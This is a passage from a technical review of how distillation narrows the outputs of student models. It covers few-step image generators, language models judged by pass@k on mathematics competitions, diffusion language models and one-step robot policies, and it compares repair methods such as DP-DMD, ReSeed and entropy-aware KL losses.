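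velocity = (starting noise − teacher's partly denoised picture) / (1 − t)

where t is the noise level the teacher has reached, with 1 for pure noise and 0 for a finished picture. The student's other steps use ordinary distribution matching. Training also stops the distribution-matching gradient from passing back through the first step. Without that block, preference scores rose quickly and diversity fell.

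On captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, DP-DMD raised the diversity of a four-step SD3.5-Medium student from 0.210 to 0.250. The teacher's diversity was 0.288, so the method recovered about half of what the student had lost. Predicted visual quality stayed the same, but the score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, fell from 1.05 to 0.99. For SDXL, DP-DMD also recovered half of the lost diversity, and the ImageReward score rose.

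DP-DMD doesn't make the student slower to use, but it adds five teacher steps to each round of training. A more important limitation is that it is applied during distillation, so someone who already has a narrow student would have to distil it again.

*A First-Step Bias* proposes ReSeed, a method for repairing a student that has already been distilled. ReSeed keeps the student's weights fixed and adds constants inside the network during the first step only. The constants are trained so that this step ends close to where the teacher would be after covering the same interval. They are the same for every prompt and noise sample, but their effect depends on the input because later layers transform them.

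For SenseFlow, a four-step student of FLUX.1-dev, ReSeed needed 233,472 constants, or 0.002% of the student's size, and 8,000 prompt-noise pairs. Diversity rose by 48.3%, from 0.158 to 0.234, close to the teacher's 0.242. FID improved from 40.2 to 34.7, but preference scores fell slightly and each picture took 0.25% longer to generate. Training requires the teacher, which rules out students such as FLUX Schnell, whose teacher is not public.

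The same researchers compared ReSeed with DP-DMD on two teachers, training all the students themselves.

| | SD3-Medium diversity | SD3-Medium FID | SD3.5-Medium diversity | SD3.5-Medium FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.269 | 32.2 | 0.283 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary student | 0.214 | 37.4 | 0.236 | 32.5 |
| DP-DMD student | 0.282 | 43.3 | 0.325 | 29.1 |
| Student with ReSeed | 0.294 | 33.5 | 0.328 | 29.3 |

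DP-DMD scored 9% lower than the ordinary student on SD3-Medium and 4% lower on SD3.5-Medium, as measured by HPS, another model of human preferences. ReSeed scored 1.5% and 2.8% lower. DP-DMD did better in its developers' tests, so its settings may not have suited these students.

ReSeed's constants can also be scaled after training. On SD3-Medium, multiplying them by 1.5 raised diversity from 0.291 to 0.319 but lowered the preference scores further. Random constants barely changed diversity, which was 0.219 against 0.214 for the unmodified student. The improvement therefore comes from imitating the teacher's first step, not merely from disturbing the student's.

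ReSeed was less successful on video. For a four-step student of Wan2.1, it recovered 56% of the lost diversity, but imaging quality fell from 0.698 to 0.675 and the motion score from 0.531 to 0.329. The teacher's motion score was 0.371, so the student's videos may have had too much motion before ReSeed was applied. By the same diversity measure, Chen and colleagues' video student, which learns partly from reference videos, was no more diverse than an ordinary DMD2 student. This fits the small gains in content that they reported.

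It's unclear how much these repairs would help an overseer. All the repaired students in the table are more diverse than their teachers, so high diversity doesn't mean that a student copies its teacher faithfully. Diversity can also rise because some pictures stray from the prompt. No one has published a test of any of the three repairs like the one by Wang and colleagues, which generates hundreds of pictures per prompt and counts the prompts that the model eventually gets right. Such a test would show whether the student has regained valid kinds of picture.

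### Students that copy the teacher's pairing

The distribution-matching loss doesn't depend on which noise produces which picture, so a student could pair noise with pictures differently from its teacher and still match the teacher's distribution perfectly. Li, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* that one-step students of image models mostly keep the teacher's pairings, so student and teacher produce nearly the same picture from the same noise.

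This seems to conflict with the evidence of collapse. If a student turned every sample of noise into the same picture the teacher would make from it, the student would have all of the teacher's diversity.

To measure copying, Li and colleagues take the average squared distance between the teacher's and student's pictures from the same noise, divide it by the smallest average that any re-pairing of the two sets could achieve, and subtract one. The result is zero if the original pairing is the best possible. It was 0.04 on handwritten digits and 8.55 on a simple two-dimensional chessboard pattern, where the student rearranged the pairs freely.

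A student can score zero even if it has lost much of the teacher's variety. Suppose the teacher turns four noise samples into the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the student turns the same samples into −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The student keeps the teacher's ordering, so no re-pairing brings the two sets closer and the score is zero, although the student's values are only half as spread out. A student that always drew the same picture would also score zero, because every pairing would be equally good.

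Li and colleagues' side-by-side pictures, however, show that the student's digits closely match the teacher's, so this was not a case of hidden collapse. Their students had no adversarial loss or stored pairs, so distribution matching can sometimes preserve the teacher's variety without either. This is likely in part because the student starts with the teacher's weights. Li and colleagues suggest that it then has little freedom to rearrange its pictures without leaving the distribution it is supposed to match. Students copied the teacher more closely when it had been trained for longer. The score fell from 1.05 after 1,024 rounds of teacher training to 0.04 after 8,192.

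Those experiments used only small images, of digits and of objects at 64 by 64 pixels. In the larger SD3-Medium, the ordinary student's first step responded to noise differently from the teacher's. During ReSeed training, this mismatch fell by a factor of 2.7 and diversity rose from 0.213 to 0.290. For 90% of prompts, a smaller mismatch went with higher diversity. A plausible explanation is that diversity collapses in large models because the student copies the teacher incompletely. Different noise still pushes the student in the teacher's direction, but not far enough to change the composition.

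Li and colleagues also found that the student tended to copy digits more closely when they were unlike most of the training data. If large models behaved the same way, distillation would preserve unusual pictures best, the opposite of what reverse KL would suggest. But the correlation was only moderate, and an oddly written digit is not the same as a rare kind of output.

### Changing the number of steps

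In the controlled test, the choice of objective determined whether four-step students of FLUX.1-dev kept their coverage. The first-step repairs support this on other models, since they recover diversity without adding student steps. Neither the test nor the repairs show what happens at one step, or whether a 16-step distribution-matching student would keep its coverage.

One-step students could well behave differently from students with more steps. In the earlier example with two well-separated modes, most of the unavoidable error disappeared between one step and four. MeanFlow might therefore keep its coverage at four steps and still fail at one, perhaps by generating blends of different pictures. The repairs also require more than one step, because they leave the composition open after the first step and settle it in later ones.

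The number of steps may also affect diversity indirectly, by influencing developers' choice of objective. Wu and colleagues note that students that follow the teacher's path often get worse when they have very few steps, especially if the teacher is large. They tested Hyper-SD, a released student that follows the teacher's path and takes eight steps. On COCO captions, its diversity was 0.297, slightly above the teacher's 0.278, but its visual quality score was only 3.93, compared with 4.76 for the teacher and 4.67 for a four-step DP-DMD student. A developer who wants sharp pictures in four steps therefore has a good reason to choose distribution matching, which reduces diversity.

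The missing experiment would train students of one teacher with several objectives, including distribution matching without an adversarial loss, each at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with the same data and guidance. If the objective alone is responsible, DMD2 should stay narrow at 16 steps and MeanFlow should stay varied at one. If the number of steps matters in itself, both should lose coverage with fewer steps. Researchers would have to compare students of similar quality, because blurred or faulty pictures can look diverse. They would also have to test the students throughout training, because DMD2's coverage rose before it fell.

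A simpler experiment would run the same trained student with one, two and then four steps, leaving its weights unchanged. This requires a student that works with any number of steps. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) describes one, which learns the whole range of clean pictures that the teacher could produce from each noise level.

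## Language models: how much of the teacher's range survives

Given repeated attempts, distilled language models usually solve more problems than they could before distillation, but often fewer than their teachers can. Someone deciding whether to replace a teacher with its student needs to know what the student lacks, while a developer who can't afford to run the teacher cares more about whether distillation improved the small model.

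### The same student against two baselines

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Influence-Directed Distillation*. They gave a copy of Qwen3-8B extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used it as the teacher and distilled it on-policy into the original Qwen3-8B. The two models are the same size, so a smaller network can't explain any loss. They drew 128 answers to each problem from four mathematics competitions. Each cell in the table gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

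| Competition | Before distillation | Teacher | Ordinary student | Repaired student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 / 56.7 | 60.0 / 83.3 | 61.7 / 79.1 | 63.3 / 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 / 43.3 | 53.5 / 73.3 | 47.9 / 70.7 | 50.0 / 76.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 6.7 / 26.7 | 30.0 / 50.0 | 37.5 / 49.5 | 37.6 / 56.7 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 23.3 / 33.3 | 46.7 / 63.3 | 38.6 / 60.8 | 40.1 / 63.3 |

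With sixteen attempts, the ordinary student solved 22 to 28 percentage points more of the problems than before distillation, and 0.5 to 4.2 points fewer than its teacher. On AIME 2024 and the February HMMT, it beat the teacher with one attempt but trailed with sixteen, which would be expected if distillation had narrowed its range of answers. On the other two tests it trailed with both one and sixteen attempts, so it may just be less capable than the teacher.

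These gaps are small. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, from two exams of 15, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. But when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary student again trailed at pass@16 on all four competitions, by 1.3 to 7.6 points. The gaps run in the same direction in all eight comparisons, which is better evidence than any one of them.

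The coding results were less favorable when compared with the student's scores before distillation. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, distillation raised pass@1 from 64.6% to 69.5%, while pass@16 fell from 73.5% to 72.9%. Both scores rose on LiveCodeBench, a harder test.

### Tokens where the teacher is unsure

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss at individual tokens by counting positions where a model's entropy was at least 1 nat, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. On AIME problems, these positions made up 18.5% of the tokens written by a Qwen3-8B teacher and 6.8% of those written by its 1.7-billion-parameter student. Some of the missing uncertainty may concern only phrasing, but in mathematics these are often positions where there are several valid ways to continue.

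Their student learned by minimising reverse KL, estimated from the one token it sampled at each position. Jin and colleagues tested that signal in a toy model with 80 possible tokens. When the teacher's distribution was sharply peaked, the student's most probable token changed about 7 times during training. When the teacher spread its probability widely, it changed about 84 times, and the student never settled on a stable set of likely tokens.

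Their fix adds a forward KL term only at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. If the teacher splits its probability 90:10 between two tokens, its entropy is 0.33 nats, so training uses reverse KL alone. If it splits 40:30:30 among three, its entropy is 1.09 nats, and the extra term penalises the student for giving too little probability to any of the three, including ones it never samples. To save memory, they compute the term over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The term was active at roughly 15% to 20% of positions.

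The table averages results over six mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives single-answer accuracy, then pass@8, in percent. The first method trains on answers the teacher wrote, mainly with forward KL.

| Student size | Teacher's answers | Ordinary on-policy | On-policy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18.5 / 34.7 | 19.8 / 36.6 | 20.9 / 37.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.5 / 47.2 | 30.2 / 48.3 | 31.2 / 50.7 |
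| 4 billion | 36.6 / 58.0 | 41.5 / 56.7 | 43.3 / 61.8 |

The repair helped students of every size. With ordinary on-policy training, the largest student showed the familiar trade-off: it was 4.9 points more accurate with one attempt than when trained on the teacher's answers, but 1.3 points less accurate with eight. The smaller students showed no such trade-off, but they also trained on easier problems. These scores compare students with one another, so they don't measure how much of the teacher's coverage the students kept.

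Raising entropy alone was less effective than Jin and colleagues' repair. They also tried rewarding the student for high entropy, which kept entropy about as high as the repair did, but pass@8 was lower on two of four benchmarks and equal on the other two. The student's probabilities were also further from the teacher's at uncertain tokens, so some of its extra entropy did not match the teacher's distribution.

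Using only forward KL at every token didn't help either. Its pass@8 averaged 47.3% over the same four benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Zucchet and Linderman found that forward KL reliably raises entropy, but here that didn't improve coverage, at least within eight attempts.

### Many small losses of entropy

Yang and colleagues traced the loss to individual training updates. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, and let y be the token the student sampled. The update's strength and direction depend on

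A = ln p(y) − ln q(y)

which is positive if the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does. They proved that a small update with learning rate η changes the student's entropy H by approximately

η × A × D, where D = Σ q(x)² [ln q(x) + H] − q(y) [ln q(y) + H]

Suppose the student continues with algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20%. D is −0.09 if it sampled algebra and 0.35 if it sampled geometry, so encouraging algebra lowers entropy and encouraging geometry raises it. Discouraging either one has the opposite effect. We can't predict how an update will change entropy from the teacher's disagreement alone, because the change also depends on the probability the student already gave the token.

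Yang and colleagues measured the largest total loss of entropy where teacher and student almost agreed. Each update there changes very little, but there are a great many of them. Some entropy was also lost where the two models disagreed sharply.

Their repair leaves updates that raise entropy alone and multiplies the others by

w = |p(y) − q(y)| / [p(y) + q(y)]

If the student gives a token a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 84%, w is 0.02 and the update is close to zero. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, w is 0.82, so the student still learns to avoid a likely mistake. The method needs only the teacher's probability for the sampled token, whereas Jin and colleagues' fix needs the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at uncertain positions.

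The repaired 8-billion-parameter student matched or beat its teacher's pass@16 on every competition. The 4-billion-parameter version beat its teacher on two and trailed by about 3 points on the other two. Its token entropies also moved back towards the teacher's. On AIME 2024, the share of nearly certain tokens (entropy below 0.1 nats) was 57% for the teacher, 74% for the ordinary student and 55% for the repaired one.

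Discarding every update that lowers entropy would be simpler, but it lowers accuracy because the student needs some of those updates to improve. When Yang and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 82.0%, close to the full method's 83.3%, but pass@1 fell to 52.1%, below the ordinary student's 54.6%.

*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, adding forward KL at the positions where teacher and student disagree most. At many of these positions, the student severely under-represented the teacher's modes. Both diagnoses can be right, because most of the lost entropy can come from the many positions where the models nearly agree, while the missing alternatives come from the few where they strongly disagree. Those few positions should matter more to an overseer who needs a different solution.

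### Overconfidence as a shortcut

Reverse KL can also make a student overconfident when it compares full distributions instead of sampled tokens. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, explain this by singling out the target token, the one that comes next in the training text. If the student gives it probability q, then

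reverse KL = (mismatch on the target) + (1 − q) × (mismatch among the other tokens)

The mismatch on the target measures how differently the two models split probability between the target and everything else. The mismatch among the others measures how differently they divide the remaining probability.

Suppose the teacher gives the target 60% and two alternatives 20% each, while the student gives the target 60% and the alternatives 36% and 4%. The target term is zero and the other term is 0.4 × 0.37, so the loss is 0.147. The student could lower the loss by learning to balance the alternatives. But it could also lower it to 0.132 by raising the target to 70% and keeping the 9:1 ratio between the alternatives, even though it would then be wrong about the target and no better on the alternatives.

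Luong and colleagues remove this shortcut by replacing the factor (1 − q) with a constant, usually 0.5. Raising the target's probability then no longer reduces the penalty for mismatch among the alternatives. Multiplying the original term by a constant while keeping the factor (1 − q) didn't produce the same improvement, which supports their explanation.

The new loss increased diversity only modestly, however. Distinct-2, the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct, was 0.755 for a student trained with forward KL, 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.622 with the new loss, which therefore closed about a seventh of the gap. Average confidence was 0.75 under forward KL and 0.91 under reverse KL. Forward KL and reverse KL students were about equally varied by another measure, the overlap in wording between different outputs.

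Answer quality improved more clearly. For all three teacher-student pairs in the main comparison, the new loss gave answers closer to the reference answers than forward or reverse KL, averaged over five sets of instructions. These results are good evidence for the loss as a training method but weaker evidence about coverage, because both diversity measures concern wording.

### Choosing a teacher the student can follow

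A student may miss solutions because its network represents a problem differently from its teacher's. *Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that connects this mismatch to repeated sampling. Suppose a problem has M kinds of correct solution, each starting with different tokens, and the teacher chooses each kind with probability c/M, so its total chance of success is c. A fully trained student then gives each kind a probability of at least c/M − e, where e grows with the distance between the features that the two networks compute for possible next tokens.

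The chance of finding each kind within k samples then follows as it does for pass@k, and adding up over the M kinds gives

expected number of kinds found in k samples ≥ M × [1 − (1 − c/M + e)^k]

If there are five kinds and the teacher succeeds half the time, each kind has a probability of 0.1. With sixteen samples, a student that loses nothing finds at least 4.1 kinds on average. That guarantee falls to 2.8 if e is 0.05 and to 0.7 if e is 0.09.

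The theorem gives a limited reason to prefer a compatible teacher. It assumes a simplified student with fixed features, and it compares teachers that are equally successful and favour none of the solutions, whereas real teachers usually favour some solutions over others. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they compare lower bounds, so a student of the less compatible teacher could still find more solutions.

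In a test of this idea, the teacher could change from token to token. The student had to solve a mathematics problem and write a program for a graphics chip in the same response, with a specialist teacher for each. When training used whichever teacher's next-token probabilities were closer to the student's, pass@16 rose from 15.0% to 29.3%. Students of a single teacher reached 20.1% and 13.1%. Assigning each teacher to its own specialty gave only 20.9%, so having two specialists doesn't alone explain the gain.

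Compatibility was less useful in another experiment, where the student wrote only graphics programs. Training on the more confident teacher at each token gave a pass@16 of 82%, compared with 69% for training on the closer teacher. A student trained only on the graphics specialist ended at 49%, below its starting score of 53% and far below the teacher's 78%. Its pass@1 also fell from 9.6% to 4.5%, so it had become worse at the task rather than settling on a few good solutions.

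### When distillation adds solutions

Distillation can also help a small model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning steps its much larger R1 model writes before answering. The distilled version scored well above the original at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

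Unlike the distilled model, the models that Yue and colleagues examined after reinforcement learning did better than their originals with a few attempts but worse with many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, one 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* gives reasons, such as limits on answer length, to doubt some crossovers of this kind. The distilled model's lead doesn't depend on a crossover, but it is a lead over the same model before distillation, so R1 may still solve many problems that its student can't.

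Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to find out which part of the traces was responsible. A trace can show a way of reasoning, such as checking intermediate results, and can also contain facts or techniques the student doesn't know. They trained a student only on the teacher's answers to questions the original model could already solve at least occasionally. They compared it with DeepSeek's released student, which had reportedly learned from 800,000 of R1's responses.

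Both students became more accurate on a single attempt, but only DeepSeek's solved meaningfully more problems when given many attempts. Kim and colleagues' own student improved on easier questions but got worse on the hardest. They conclude that new knowledge expands coverage, but new reasoning patterns alone don't. This is plausible, but the students also differed in the amount and content of their training, so the experiment doesn't isolate knowledge as the cause.

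A later method also succeeded by focusing on problems near the limit of what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find these problems, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the original model's for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

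On-policy distillation is less suited to filling gaps in knowledge. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students of a teacher with a new skill soon got more than 95% of their training problems exactly right. When the teacher instead had knowledge that the students lacked, the students never got more than about 30% right. The teacher gave the correct digits high probability, while the students spread their probability over candidates they couldn't distinguish. This gave the students plenty of variety, but it would have helped an overseer mainly as a warning that they lacked the facts.

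The choice of training objective can make such gaps easier to close. Song and Zheng describe synthetic tasks in which forward KL transferred facts better than reverse KL, whether the teacher or the student had written the text. This is expected because forward KL penalizes the student for missing outputs the teacher produces.

### When coverage barely changes

Song and Zheng caution that on-policy students don't always lose coverage, and that single-attempt accuracy and coverage can change independently. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), pass@64 on text problems barely changed, from 80.4% for the original model to 80.0% after on-policy distillation. On problems that combined text and images, distillation raised coverage, and students trained with forward and reverse KL had identical pass@64.

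Wei and colleagues' ordinary coding student is another example. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, its pass@64 was 93.8%, compared with 93.6% for its teacher and 92.4% before distillation. On MBPP+, all three scores were within about half a point of 77%. Many of these problems are so easy to solve within 64 attempts that the tests leave little room to detect a loss.

The difficulty of the test can also change which method looks best. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles like those in training, forward KL gave better coverage, and the direction of the KL mattered more than the source of the training answers. On harder puzzles, students trained partly on their own answers (on-policy training) scored 10% to 15% higher at both pass@1 and pass@10, under either KL direction.

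### Few-step diffusion language models

Most students in these comparisons generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts from fully masked or scrambled text and fills in or revises many tokens at each step. Using fewer steps makes it faster, but it must then predict more tokens at once.

Suppose a sentence should end with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A model that generates words in order samples "New" or "Los" first, then the matching second word. A diffusion model that fills both positions in one step samples each word independently, with "New" or "Los" in the first position and "York" or "Angeles" in the second, so half its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York".

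In practice, a model has to give each position its own probabilities. *Infinite Mask Diffusion for Few-Step Distillation* (2026) explains that a joint prediction would need a probability for every possible combination of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten positions have about 10⁴⁷ combinations.

The resulting mistake is called factorisation error. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) measures it by the KL divergence from the correct joint distribution to the one with independent tokens:

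factorisation error = Σ p(x) ln { p(x) / [p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × …] }

Here p(x) is the probability of a whole combination, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities at each position. In the city example, the error is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it disappears if the model fills in one word and then runs again before choosing the other. In real models, the error grows as each step covers more of the process.

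Factorisation error makes outputs look more varied. The correct answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats and the independent draws have 1.39, with all the extra entropy coming from cities that don't exist. If the two words share no other random input, a one-step student can produce a real city every time only by always choosing the same one, which loses a mode. Shared randomness would avoid both problems, since a single random draw could determine both words. In an image generator, the starting noise provides this shared randomness.

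Distillation methods try to reduce the error by using the teacher's slower generation to train the student. *Infinite Mask Diffusion* describes some methods that train the student to approximate what the teacher produces over several steps, and others that train it on pairs, each consisting of a starting point and the text the teacher generated from it.

Some few-step students produce text as good as their teachers'. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) introduces a distillation method called D-MMD and applies it to a model that generates text in blocks. A 16-step student matched its 256-step teacher. On web text, D-MMD also did better than an earlier method whose students got worse over repeated rounds of distillation.

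The usual measurements can't show that such students kept their diversity. One is generative perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model. A lower score normally means more fluent writing, but *Beyond Single Tokens* warns that a collapsed model can easily get close to 1, the best possible score. Researchers therefore report entropy alongside perplexity.

That entropy often describes only a single text. *Beyond Masks* (2026) computes it from how often each token occurs within one sample:

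entropy = −Σ (share of the text that is token x) × ln(share of the text that is token x)

A text that repeats one word has zero entropy, so entropy can detect that kind of collapse. But a student that wrote the same well-written paragraph 1,000 times would have normal entropy and good perplexity. To test whether it had kept the teacher's range, researchers would have to sample many texts for the same prompt and compare their meanings, as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3.

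## Robot policies: whether one-step students keep several ways to act

A policy maps a robot's sensor readings to its next actions. Modern policies usually output a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and then plan again from new readings. Often more than one action would work. Suppose human demonstrators steered a robot past a post, half the time on the left and half on the right. A policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the two routes and drives into the post, while one that always goes left avoids the post but loses the right-hand route. So a policy can lose variety by averaging different ways to act or by dropping some of them, and success rates normally reveal only the averaging.

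### From game-playing agents to one-step robot policies

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained networks to imitate agents that had learned to play Atari games. The students played as well as their teachers with much smaller networks, and one student could learn several games from several teachers. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared the many variants of the method then in use and found that subtle differences between them could drastically change what the student was trained to do.

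Like the image students, robot students mostly use fewer sampling steps rather than fewer parameters. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) applies diffusion to action chunks, which are short sequences of actions. Part of its appeal was that different starting noise could lead to different valid movements. Flow policies are similar, but their network predicts the velocity that carries noise to an action.

Taking many denoising steps makes a robot slow to react. Prasad, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Policy*, therefore applied consistency distillation, which few-step image models also use. They take a noisy action chunk, have the teacher remove a little of the noise, and penalise the student if its final outputs from the two versions differ. On a laptop, the one-step student needed 21 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 192 for a 15-step diffusion policy. In simulation, it succeeded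 92% of the time on the Square task, compared with 93% for the slowest and best diffusion policy. On the harder Tool Hang task, the success rates were 70% and 79%.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge a loss of variety in Push-T, a test in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Their student favoured one side of the block, but so did its teacher. They suspect the teacher's deterministic sampling caused this, since the original diffusion policy adds fresh noise at every step. They also started the student from noise with less spread than usual, which raised success but probably reduced variety further.

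Other developers have used distribution matching for robots. *One-Step Flow Policy* (2026) says that consistency distillation often averages over possible actions and gives imprecise movements, while distribution matching gives sharper movements but severely limits their diversity.

### Matching whole sets of trajectories

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow to One Step*, designed a loss to prevent both failures. For each observation, a 50-step flow policy generates 16 trajectories and the student generates 16 of its own, each in one step. The loss is a two-way Chamfer distance:

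loss = (average squared distance from each teacher trajectory to the nearest student trajectory) + (average squared distance from each student trajectory to the nearest teacher trajectory)

Suppose eight of the teacher's trajectories pass one metre to the left of the post's centre and eight pass one metre to the right. If all the student's trajectories go straight ahead, every distance is 1, so both averages are 1 and the loss is 2. If they all go left, the second average is zero, but half the teacher's trajectories are two metres from their nearest match, so the first average and the loss are both 2. A student that goes both ways has a loss of zero.

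However, the loss barely enforces the correct proportions. Fifteen trajectories to the left and one to the right also give zero loss. If a student rarely goes right, its 16 trajectories will often include none to the right, and training will correct it. But if it goes right 30% of the time, its expected loss is only 0.007. The objective therefore preserves coverage better than it preserves the teacher's probabilities, which matter for calibration.

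On eight simulated household tasks, the teacher succeeded 74.1% of the time and the student, which produced actions 14 times as fast, succeeded 68.6% of the time. Consistency Policy succeeded 16.3% of the time. This is weak evidence against consistency distillation, because an ordinary 50-step diffusion policy reached only 18.7% on the same tasks. Better perception may also explain part of the gap. Dong and colleagues' models combine colour images, depth and 3D points, and leaving out either the colour images or the depth lowered success by about 14 percentage points in a separate test.

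Dong and colleagues inferred the student's variety from success rates and the kinds of failure they saw on a real robot, without counting its different ways of acting. An undistilled flow policy cut to one step failed 145 of 150 trials. They classed 109 of those failures as mode collapse, in which the robot, for example, hovered near an object without grasping it or wavered between two objects. Only 3 of the student's 45 failures were of this kind. This is good evidence that the student wasn't blending different ways of acting, but it doesn't show that the student kept several, because a student that always went left would also avoid these failures.

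### Counting routes before and after distillation

A policy that always goes left from one starting point and always right from another looks varied overall, even though it has only one way to act from each. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024) therefore measures the entropy of behaviour from the same starting state. It introduces D3IL, a set of robot tasks with varied demonstrations. In one task, Avoiding, a robot arm has to reach a finishing line without touching six cylinders, and the demonstrations contain 24 successful routes.

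*Hybrid Consistency Policy* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counted the routes each policy took on this task, before and after distillation. The student takes some ordinary diffusion steps, with fresh noise at each, and then jumps straight to the finished action chunk. The table shows results from 100 simulated trials per policy.

| Policy | Steps before the jump | Routes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
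| Teacher, fresh noise at each of 80 steps | | 6 | 89% |
| Undistilled policy, 50 deterministic steps | | 1 | 100% |
| Student, late jump | 25 | 5 | 87% |
| Student, early jump | 5 | 1 | 86% |

The late-jumping student kept nearly all of the teacher's ways of acting. It lost none on a real robot, where in 20 trials per task it used four routes in Avoiding, two directions in Push-T and two orders for picking up a pair of objects. It also cut the time per action chunk from 0.54 to 0.17 seconds, but its success rate on Push-T was 55%, compared with the teacher's 70%. The early-jumping student lost the routes because it jumped before they had separated.

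The undistilled policy with deterministic sampling also used a single route, which supports Prasad and colleagues' suspicion. In theory, deterministic sampling and sampling with fresh noise draw from the same distribution, but with an imperfect network, fresh noise may give the sampler more chances to reach another mode.

Changing the student's architecture may also help. *CoRDE* (2026) distils a diffusion policy into a group of small expert networks, each covering part of the behaviour. On the D3IL benchmark, these students matched or exceeded the teacher's success rate and kept nearly the same entropy.

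### Cutting steps without distillation

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the number of steps from the effects of retraining. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) separated them in *When One Step Is Enough* by running the same trained flow policies with one step and with their usual four to ten. Six of the seven policies were vision-language-action models, which are large policies that act on camera images and written instructions. In simulation, the two settings had equivalent success rates, within three percentage points, in 23 of 36 comparisons.

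Variety usually fell with one step, though. On the Avoiding task, the policy π0.5 succeeded about equally often with one step and ten, but over 200 trials it found only 8 successful routes with one step, compared with 19 with ten. Its entropy on the D3IL scale was 0.29 rather than 0.74, which is like having two or three equally common routes instead of ten. Three other policies each used exactly one route when run with one step, and succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. At a later stage of training, however, π0.5 was slightly more varied with one step than with ten.

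Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, give the reason why a single step narrows a flow policy. At pure noise, the best prediction of the velocity is the average action minus the starting noise. Taking one full step adds this velocity to the noise:

starting noise + (average action − starting noise) = average action

The noise cancels, so a perfectly trained flow policy run in a single step would produce the same action chunk every time, the average of the demonstrated ones. Real networks only approximate this, and small early differences can still grow into different routes. The average is usually a good action because the camera images and instructions leave little choice about what to do. Where there is a choice, replanning may help, because once the robot has drifted slightly left of a post, nearly all the demonstrations from that position continue left.

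This result applies to skipping steps. A distilled one-step student can do better at keeping several ways to act. A consistency student, for example, is trained to match the endpoints of the teacher's paths, which can differ from one another even though the average of all actions is a single point.

### Diffusion policies that collapse before distillation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, showed that an ordinary diffusion policy can lose modes without distillation or a cut in steps. They started Push-T with the block facing exactly the wrong way, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They also paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image. Even so, each of the ten policies they trained settled on one direction, which it used in 97.6% of attempts on average. Eight never used the other in 50 attempts. The preferred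 direction differed between training runs, so the task didn't favour either one.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an exact calculation based on the demonstrations. With the same sampler and number of steps, the calculation produced both directions about equally often, so the problem was in what the network had learned. From 256 starting noise samples, the exact calculation gave action chunks resembling 174 different demonstrations, while the trained networks' outputs resembled 2.6 on average.

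They trace this to training, which pairs actions with noise at random. Action chunks contain few numbers, and the chunks for the two directions lie close together, so after adding noise it is often impossible to tell which direction an input came from. The best prediction is then the average of the two. As the noise falls, the network has to switch from the average to one direction or the other, depending on small differences in its input. In response to those differences, the trained networks' predictions changed only 5.6% as much as the exact calculation's.

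The repair changes only how noise samples are paired with action chunks, leaving the network and the sampling procedure the same. For each batch, an algorithm called Hungarian matching chooses the pairing that minimizes the total distance. Suppose the actions are −1 and 1 and the noise samples are 0.8 and −0.3. Pairing −1 with 0.8 and 1 with −0.3 gives a total distance of 3.1, so the algorithm chooses the opposite pairing, which gives 0.9. Each direction then tends to get its own region of noise, without anyone labeling the directions.

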